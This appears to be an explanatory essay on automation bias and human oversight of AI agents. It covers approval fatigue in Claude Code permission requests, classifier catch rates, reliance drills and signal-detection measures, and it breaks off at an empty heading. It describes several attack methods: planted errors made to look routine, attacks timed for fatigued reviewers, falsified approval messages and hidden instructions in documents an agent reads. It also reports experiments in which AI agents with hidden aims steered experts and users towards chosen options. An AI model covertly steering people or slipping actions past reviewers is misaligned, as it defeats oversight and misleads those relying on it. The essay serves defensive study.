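# Over-trust in automated AI decisions as a security weakness, and the training used against it

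## What automation bias is and how it weakens security

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own correct judgement. Researchers first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and later among doctors, soldiers and officials who use software to help them make decisions. It matters for security because many organisations rely on a person at the end of an automated process to stop the machine's mistakes. For example, a bank clerk confirms a payment that fraud software has cleared, or a programmer approves a command that an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions to carry out tasks) is about to run. Arrangements that let a person check, correct or stop an automated system are called human oversight. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a review of about 60 papers, notes that calls for more oversight make users “the last line of defense against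 AI failures”. If those users nearly always agree with the machine, an attacker who can influence its output will usually get past them too.

### Terms

Later work usually repeats the definition of automation bias given by Mosier and colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes it: people use automated cues as “a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing”, which leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A writer makes a commission error by letting a spelling checker change a colleague's surname to a common noun, and an omission error by sending a letter with "form" instead of "from" because the checker did not underline it.

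Automation complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has been reliable. For example, a shop assistant may stop checking the till after a year of correct totals. This differs from automation bias, in which the assistant remembers a shelf price of $3 but still charges the $5 shown on the till. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) cites a fatal case, in which a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its software did not account for people crossing outside a marked crossing, and the police said the crash would have been "entirely avoidable" if the human driver had been watching the road.

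Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A much-cited 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley calls these faults misuse and disuse. A driver who follows the satnav into a closed street over-relies on it, while a driver who ignores its correct warning of a traffic jam under-relies on it. Calibrated trust matches how reliable the machine is in each situation. A driver with calibrated trust follows the satnav on the motorway but reads the signs near roadworks, where the map may be out of date.

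Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour, and point out that a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance more narrowly than most, as following the AI on a problem that the user would have solved better alone. By that definition, a trainee who could not have spotted the error is not over-reliant. This matters for security because more vigilance will not help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to see what is wrong.

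### Causes

Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed 74 papers in 2012 and judged automation bias “a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields”, according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Researchers agree less about why it happens.

There is good evidence that effort affects automation bias. People prefer mental shortcuts, such as accepting an answer that is already on the screen. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this preference a strong predictor of automation bias. They cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. The finding on effort is firmer evidence of a cause, because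 experimenters can randomly assign extra work but not attitudes. It also suggests that the effort of checking depends partly on design. For example, a form that requires a written reason for every rejection makes accepting easier by comparison.

Experiments, many of them in flight and process-control simulators, have long supported divided attention as a cause of over-trust in automation. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. They found it in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. They also judged that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. In their view, complacency and bias overlap, and attention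 is central to both, since someone may look at contradictory evidence and still not take it in. Their conclusion about training rests on studies from before 2010 and applies more to eliminating the bias than to reducing it.

The effect of long experience of correct output is harder to isolate. Parasuraman and Riley listed the reliability and consistency of automation among the factors that affect how well people monitor it, and Bengio and colleagues report that early encounters with a system strongly shape later behaviour. For example, *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers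 rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

Those are very large drops, but every reader saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment cannot show how much of the drop those suggestions caused. The tool also erred in 12 of 40 cases, which makes it a poor model of one that a hospital would keep. The results do show that expertise reduces the problem without removing it. This fits the warning in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) that knowledgeable users can make even obvious errors. Experience of the job and experience of the machine may have opposite effects. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a patient safety article that draws on the review by Goddard and colleagues, reports that people rely on technology less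 as they gain confidence in their own decisions. However, growing familiarity with the technology can lead clinicians to doubt their instincts and accept its mistakes.

The most contested cause is the belief that the machine is better. Bengio and colleagues include it among the reasons why people follow wrong advice, and the link with favourable attitudes in the labelling experiment is consistent with this. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, whose work *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* summarises, ran three studies in which people assessed teachers with the help of a numerical prediction. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, others that a human expert had. In none of the studies did people follow the algorithm more than the expert, and in the third, with civil servants, they followed it less. Perhaps people defer to advice in general, and most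 of them now get it from a machine, but the security problem is the same either way.

The strength of the effect also varies, and Bengio and colleagues note that it seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. It is not yet known whether chatbots make the effect worse. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the output deserves, but reports no study that tested this directly.

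### Why skipping a check can be reasonable

Much of this behaviour makes sense on average. Checking takes time, most output is fine, and a check does not always find the error. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs down should check only if

error rate × loss × chance of catching the error > cost of checking.

Suppose a machine errs in 0.5% of its outputs and each error costs $2,000. Checking an output takes $10 of a reviewer's working time and catches 80% of errors. Checking 1,000 outputs would then cost $10,000 and catch four of the five expected errors, saving $8,000. The organisation would be $2,000 better off without the checks, so the reviewer skips them. Checking saves money only when the error rate exceeds 0.625%.

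The check is also worth less as the machine improves and its error rate falls. The reviewer may get worse too. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. A fall of that size would lower the 80% in the example to about 75%, and the value of the check to $7.50. The reviewer also spends $10 of their own time on the check but rarely bears the $2,000 loss, which usually falls on the employer or a customer. This is one reason to expect accountability to make a difference.

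### What an attacker changes

The calculation assumes that errors are accidental and that each causes an average loss. An attacker, however, chooses which payment to target and will aim for the largest that can pass through the queue. If that payment is $500,000, the $2,000 average is no longer relevant. With the same 80% catch rate and $10 cost, checking pays once more than one output in 40,000 carries such an attack.

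Past reliability cannot settle whether fewer than one in 40,000 outputs is bad. By a standard rule of thumb, a reviewer would need about 120,000 clean outputs in a row to show this with 95% confidence, and even then the figure would only describe a period without attacks. It would not predict the next output once someone has tampered with the data behind a recommendation or has hidden instructions in a document that an AI agent reads. An attacker can also wait until the machine has built up a good record. The radiologists similarly saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one.

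The 80% catch rate describes accidental errors, so it can't be assumed to hold for planted ones. An attacker will make a planted error look like the outputs that reviewers approve without checking. Complacency makes this easy, because reviewers who save effort by skipping whatever looks routine show an attacker what to imitate. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, also lets the attacker choose a moment when the reviewer is less attentive. Researchers have reproduced this situation by hiding dangerous commands among routine approval requests.

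Spot checks solve only part of the problem. A reviewer who checks a random one in 20 outputs and catches 80% of the bad ones stops 4% of attacks. An attacker who tries ten times still has about a two in three chance of never being caught. Random checks therefore work better against someone who needs many attempts than against someone who needs only one. For the most damaging actions, there is a strong case for checking every time.

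### How to measure oversight

In ordinary work, nobody knows which AI outputs were wrong, so nobody can count the errors a reviewer let through. Surveys of trust can't provide that count because they measure attitudes rather than behavior. Raees and Papangelis screened 729 search results for experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI through people's behavior, and kept 22. Twenty of those used novices, so the review provides little evidence about professionals.

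The usual solution is a seeded test, in which the organisation places a known bad case among ordinary work and sees whether the reviewer catches it. The share of bad cases that the reviewer stops is the catch rate. Hunter and colleagues propose a version for AI advice, called a reliance drill, and compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Someone secretly alters the AI's output to include a mistake, and the user passes by rejecting it. The mistake must be serious enough to matter without being obvious. Where nobody can say in advance how serious that is, they suggest planting errors of varying size and seeing which ones go unnoticed. An unannounced drill in live work gives a more realistic result but may do harm if nobody stops the planted error in time. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Bengio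 and colleagues list reliance drills among the proposed remedies for over-reliance on AI, but Hunter and colleagues do not report a trial.

Getting an AI to produce a deliberately wrong answer can be difficult. Hunter and colleagues got GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a convincing wrong diagnosis simply by instructing it to mislead. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, tried something similar with a newer model in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). The model refused all five times, and its explanation sometimes revealed the planted error. They now use ordinary code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

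A catch rate alone misleads, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100%. “A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion”, as Peh and colleagues put it. The missing number is the false alarm rate, the share of good cases that the reviewer wrongly stops. Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of sensitivity, *d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the reviewer is better at telling bad from good. Four invented reviewers show the difference:

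| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 0% | none |
| Rejects everything | 100% | 100% | none |
| Suspicious | 95% | 40% | 1.9 |
| Discriminating | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |

If five of 1,000 outputs were bad, the suspicious reviewer would stop nearly 400 good outputs to catch almost all five, while the discriminating reviewer would stop about 50 to catch four. Few workplaces would tolerate the suspicious reviewer for long, but a seeded test that doesn't count false alarms may even teach people to be that suspicious. Hunter and colleagues worry that drills could push users to rely too little on AI, or to turn to AI tools that their employer does not monitor, and recommend a debriefing after every drill.

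How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the standard formula for how much likelier the evidence must be if an output is wrong than if it is right before the reviewer should stop it. Leaving aside any reward for correct decisions, this threshold equals the odds that the output is right, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm and divided by the cost of a miss. With an error rate of 0.5%, the odds are 199 to 1. If a false alarm costs $100 and a miss costs $2,000, the threshold is about 10, so the reviewer should let an output pass unless the signs of error are fairly strong. If a miss costs $50,000, the threshold drops to 0.4, and the reviewer should stop some outputs even though the evidence favours their being right. A high false alarm rate therefore doesn't prove bad judgement when a single miss would be ruinous.

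Small tests also provide only weak evidence of a low miss rate. A reviewer who catches all ten seeded cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% at the same confidence takes 59 seeded cases with no misses.

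## Dangerous commands hidden among routine approval requests

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a seeded test with 1,053 cases. Each case went to a different person, so the test measures how people in general behave rather than how good any one reviewer is.

The people were using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent edits files and runs commands on the programmer's computer. Some commands can do lasting damage, such as deleting a database or sending private code to a public website, so in manual mode the agent asks for permission before most actions. A user may have to answer dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the test and the company's decision to stop relying on such approvals.

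### The experiment

An outside research firm hired the testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The same 1,053 commands also went to auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions.

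The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Because there were so many testers, similar people would probably stop between 12% and 16% in a repeat of the test.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Testers who click through requests quickly are more likely to reach the fiftieth, and they may have been careless from the start. Fatigue within a session also can't explain most of the misses, because about five in six of the testers who saw the dangerous command early approved it.

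### What a person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier stopped it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

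If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone stopped 89.0%, so the tester adds about half a percentage point.

That is less than one would expect if the two checks were unrelated. If testers had caught 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, they would have stopped about 16. They stopped six, or 5.2%, compared with 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught. Whatever made a command hard for the classifier to recognise seems to have made it hard for people too.

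Those six extra catches would also take a lot of reviewing. If each session contained 50 requests, the testers would have answered more than 52,000 requests, or nearly 9,000 for each extra catch. Dangerous commands are presumably much rarer in ordinary work than one per session, so each extra catch there would require answering even more requests.

The 116 commands are also where training could help most. A reviewer who learned to catch half of them would raise the combined rate to 94.5% and halve the number of dangerous commands that get through. But these testers had no training against over-trust, so the experiment does not show whether such training works.

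### Which requests people take seriously

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. The figure was 93% in March 2026, when Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warned of approval fatigue. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if one in 200 were harmful. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

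Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't want to review commands at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval request, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let about 20% of sessions run with automatic approval throughout.

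*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed the command but not its effect on the user's files.

People do refuse one kind of request in the same product. Claude Code can present a plan before it edits anything, and users reject 39% of these plans. Part of the difference from permission requests has nothing to do with vigilance, because users also reject safe plans that aren't what they wanted. But the rejections show that people will read a request and say no under some conditions. A plan comes once, at a natural pause, in ordinary language, and a bad one wastes the user's time. A permission request interrupts work already under way, often consists of code, and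 is nearly always harmless, so approving it is the quickest way to resume the work.

Surveys of developers support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code the agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review can miss an action's effects because they may never appear in the finished code.

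Developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed, less often approved destructive commands and three other sensitive types of action without close review. Knowing about the danger was not linked to closer review. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. It seems unlikely that hearing about incidents made people careless, and some other difference between the groups may explain the result. Still, the finding gives little reason to expect much from awareness campaigns.

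People also seem to overestimate how careful they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third admitted they had become less careful over time. More than three quarters said they look more closely at requests to write or delete something or to gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, surely fewer than they would have if they had behaved the way these practitioners say they do.

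### Whether clearer and fewer requests help

An experiment with a very different result suggests the form of the request matters. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described on screen in plain language. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the unrequested ones and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones.

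Several differences could account for the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants had no other work to do at the same time, their session was short, and more than a third of the actions they saw were bad. They also did not have to work out what a command would do. Programmers generally lack these advantages when they answer permission requests, though the experiment can't separate their effects.

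Cutting the number of requests did not make people stricter. In a second group, an automated reviewer approved eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the user. This group stopped 53.9% of the unrequested actions, slightly fewer than the people who saw all 18. But eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when hundreds of requests are cut to a handful.

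A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve each action. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan did not test that explanation.

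### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and gains if customers let it run for longer. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. Anthropic does not explain how it chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the ones it had built the classifier to block, the 89% overstates how well the classifier works. In an earlier company test, the classifier did somewhat worse, catching 83% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 70% to 91%.

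Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes independently about AI, found the human result easy to believe. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that 11% of the commands still got past the classifier, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions planted by attackers.

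A more serious problem is that the testers had nothing to lose, because they were not working on their own projects. A tester who assumed that nothing in the test environment could really break had no reason to check. A programmer whose own customer database is at risk may well be more careful, so the 13.6% should not be read as the catch rate in real work. However, Yan's participants also had nothing at stake and stopped more than half of the bad actions, so low stakes alone don't necessarily produce a rate as low as 13.6%. How closely the testers resembled ordinary users is also unclear, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text while the chart that Willison reproduces labels them "paid developers".

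Anthropic has some evidence from people with real stakes. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. The comparison is consistent with the experiment, but it can't show that auto mode caused the lower figure, because users chose their own mode. Those doing riskier work may prefer manual approval, which Anthropic's documentation recommends for sensitive work.

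The experiment also used plainly dangerous commands, not disguised ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier against synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Nobody tested people on the same attacks. Careful reading is not always enough either, because the approval message can itself be falsified, as *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) points out.

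### False alarms

The 89% can't be judged without a false alarm rate, which Anthropic didn't publish for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. In real use, people refuse 3% of permission requests, some of them rightly. If the testers refused harmless requests at that rate, their sensitivity (*d′*) would be about 0.8, less than half that of the invented "suspicious" reviewer in the previous section.

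For the classifier, Anthropic's figures from March are the closest substitute. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. A false alarm is also less disruptive than it would be with a human reviewer, because the agent can usually find another way to do the job without involving the user.

Outside researchers found much worse results on harder tasks. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automated checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on maintenance tasks written to leave unclear what the agent was allowed to touch. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without saying that a colleague's files should stay. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions and wrongly blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones.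 None of the three checkers blocked a significantly larger share of forbidden actions than of permitted ones.

The table compares these results with Yan's, with sensitivity calculated from the published rates. In Yan's results, false alarms are necessary actions that did not go ahead.

| Test | Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | Claude Code's classifier | 83% | 0.4% | 3.6 |
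| Yang and colleagues, unclear instructions | Claude Code's checker | 46% | 37% | 0.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, unclear instructions | Codex's checker | 7% | 10% | −0.2 |
| Yang and colleagues, unclear instructions | Qwen Code's checker | 20% | 31% | −0.3 |
| Yan, everyday actions | People approving each action | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Yan, everyday actions | Automated review, then people | 53.9% | 3.1% | 2.0 |

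The rows are not directly comparable because the tests used different criteria. Anthropic's experiment tested judgments of whether a command was dangerous, while Yang and colleagues tested judgments of whether the user would have wanted it. In 132 of Yang and colleagues' 143 forbidden actions, nothing in the request or the information the agent had gathered ruled the action out. When they added the missing limits to the requests and repeated the test, Claude Code's checker missed 8% of the forbidden actions and wrongly blocked only 2% of the permitted ones.

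This suggests that the user's attention is better spent on giving clear instructions before the work starts than on approving commands one at a time. No checker can know that the user meant only their own files, but the user can say so in one sentence. Careful review at the approval stage cannot fully make up for vague instructions.

### Automated review as the default

Anthropic responded by taking most approvals away from users. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its plans for individuals and teams started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. *Choose a permission mode*, in the Claude Code documentation, still listed manual approval as the starting mode for the Enterprise plan.

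The company still recommends human review for some actions. Its August announcement advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on, themselves. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. In March, Anthropic had gone further and conceded that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

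Anthropic's competitors have also automated approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in Codex that hands approvals to a separate AI agent. Cursor, another coding tool, made automated review the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak give much the same reason as Anthropic, approval fatigue. Cursor's checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures show that the checker rarely interrupts users, but without a catch rate they don't show that it is safe.

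The case for automated review of routine commands is strong, because the human check was catching little and each request distracted people from their work. But the advice to keep human review for high-stakes changes depends on reviewers being attentive, which the experiment did not test. People who rarely see a request may take it more seriously, as users seem to do with plans, or they may become complacent and assume that the classifier would have stopped anything bad. A one-off experiment can't settle this, because a workforce's habits keep changing. Airports, for comparison, continually test their baggage screeners with planted threats.

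Relying on one classifier can also make an attack easier to repeat. A command that gets past the classifier once is likely to get past it again for other customers, while a command that one programmer approves may alarm the next. The 11% that the classifier missed may therefore matter more to an attacker than the same share of misses spread across a thousand reviewers.

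## Professional analysts advised by an AI agent

The right response to the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment was to refuse them. Much expert work instead involves choosing between reasonable options, and people who rely on an expert's report assume that the expert made those choices. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial published in October 2026 by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin at Anthropic, tested that assumption. Fifty analysts worked with an AI agent that secretly favoured one of two defensible options on each decision, with a coin flip determining which one. If the analysts had ignored the agent, they would have ended up with its favoured option about half the time. On the analytical decisions, they ended up with it 86% of the time.

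### The task

The analysts worked in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with whether one thing caused another. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that all had passed a test of the subject and that 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But just under a third had at most two years' experience as analysts, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial.

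The analysts' client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory service that about 40% of its members had joined. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it. Its threshold for extending the service was a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but it did not define productivity. Each analyst spent about an hour on the data with Claude Code, then submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

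The estimate depended on four decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options, and 新智元 reports how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured:

| Decision | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
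| How to compare the farms | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted levels | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over time. If productivity rose by 7% on enrolled farms and 4% on the others, the service's estimated effect is 3 percentage points. The alternative compares the two groups' productivity directly, after adjusting statistically for other differences between them.

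Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to change whether it meets the board's threshold. For example, if the advice raised yield per hectare by 5% but also raised costs by 4%, yield per dollar spent would rise by only about 1%, so the choice of measure would decide whether the service passed.

The agent had hidden instructions to bring up its favoured option at each decision and make the strongest honest case for it. The instructions forbade lying, inventing data or concealing unfavourable results, and allowed the agent to change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. A fifth coin flip determined the agent's side on the final recommendation.

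### How much the agent's side decided

Some of the 86% is agreement that would have happened anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it with how often they chose it when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). This is consistent with the 86% if nobody chose an option just to defy the agent. In that case, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. Analysts would have made the other 28% the same way regardless of the agent's advice, and half of those matched the coin flip by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86.

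Analysts often had no prior opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The article compares this to anchoring, the long-known tendency for the first figure or proposal to pull later judgements towards it, whoever makes it.

Analysts who had already formed an opinion also deferred to the agent. In 38 cases, they had stated a preference before the agent gave its advice. They switched in 60% of the cases where the agent then disagreed and in 6% of those where it agreed, and the paper reports the effect as 53 percentage points. One analyst studied the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code for it, then argued for the opposite choice on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay,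 let use you recomendation". Thirty-eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it argued against. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). That *p*-value implies a 95% interval from about −1 to 35 points, so the effect could be zero or large. Analysts also seemed more likely, by 23 points, to recommend something that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent argued for it, but the evidence for this was weaker still (*p* = 0.110).

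By that stage there was little left to argue about, because the estimate either met the board's threshold or did not. The side the agent took on each of the four earlier decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory and used at most 50 recommendations, so the 82% needs to be confirmed with new analysts.

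If this holds up, an attacker who can alter an agent's hidden instructions does not need the agent to lie or make mistakes. For example, an agent that helps to plan a security audit could make a reasonable case for leaving out staff laptops, and reviewers would find nothing wrong with the work. KIberblick points out that a review that looks only for errors can't detect this kind of influence. Seeded tests can't detect it either, since they need a known bad case. The coin-flip method can detect it, and an organisation could use that method to measure how far its own staff defer to an agent.

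A second opinion may not help if it comes from someone using the same model. KIberblick reports that in a further check, an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese news report, relays the researchers' warning that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should argue for both options or ask for the user's view first. Asking first has limits, because analysts who had already stated a view abandoned it in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed. A more mechanical safeguard is to run the analysis with every combination of choices. Four decisions with two options each make 16 analyses, which is little extra work for an agent, and the client should be told if the recommendation holds in only some of them.

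### Whether the analysts noticed

After the task, the analysts explained each choice in writing, without access to their conversation with the agent. In these explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance. The analysts also rated their confidence in their conclusions from 0 (a coin flip) to 100 (staking their professional reputation). Those who had followed the agent every time averaged 71, while those who had departed from it at least once averaged 73.

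According to 新智元, Alex Imas of Google DeepMind called this classic subconscious manipulation, which overstates what happened. The agent argued its case openly, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and people repeat good arguments that have persuaded them. The analysts were asked on the questionnaire why they had chosen an option, not who had suggested it, so leaving out the agent did not mean denying its role. Even the 52% were not clearly wrong, because the agent's direct effect on the recommendation was uncertain.

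The written explanations turn out to be a poor way to detect deference. An auditor would have read sensible reasons and, from 85% of the analysts, no mention of an AI. Usage records may also hide deference. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to determine who had made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The model attributed about 70% of the planning decisions to users. Some of those users may have decided as the analysts did, by accepting the only option they had heard an argument for.

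People can also fail to notice when an AI steers them towards something worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options for financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers designed each decision to have one best option and three worse ones, such as a fitness tracker that did not exist. Two of the three advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and one of these also used established influence tactics. These two advisers made the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five to eight times higher.

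In the financial scenarios, 87% and 79% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Some participants evidently sensed a problem, but far too few for user ratings to be a reliable warning. The participants were not experts working in their own field, so the result complements the trial of analysts but can't show that professionals would accept bad options as readily.

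### What the trial leaves open

Both options were defensible, so the analysts did not make a mistake by deferring to the agent. Over-reliance usually means accepting a wrong answer, and an analyst with no strong view loses nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The trial also had no human adviser for comparison, and a confident colleague who spoke first and argued for only one side might have had as much influence. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, worked on invented data and had no real client. They might defend their choices harder on a subject they knew well.

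Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't choose their analysis after seeing the results. This study's plan was registered only after the first 17 participants had started. That is a real weakness, but it can hardly explain the main result, because even if those 17 had followed the agent on every decision, the other 33 would still have followed it about 79% of the time. The exploratory findings deserve more caution.

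Eleven other analysts chose to work without AI. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used the agent found serious flaws in six of the 11 analyses done without AI, but in only three of the 50 done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. A difference in flaws this large would rarely arise by chance. But analysts who turn down an AI agent may differ from the rest in skill, habits or patience, so the comparison can't show that the agent prevented the flaws.

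The agent plausibly still helped, which would make the deference easier to understand. Analysts who see an agent write sound code have some reason to trust it on other things. But skill at coding is weak evidence that the agent can judge whether a cooperative should care more about land or money.

### Whether experience protects

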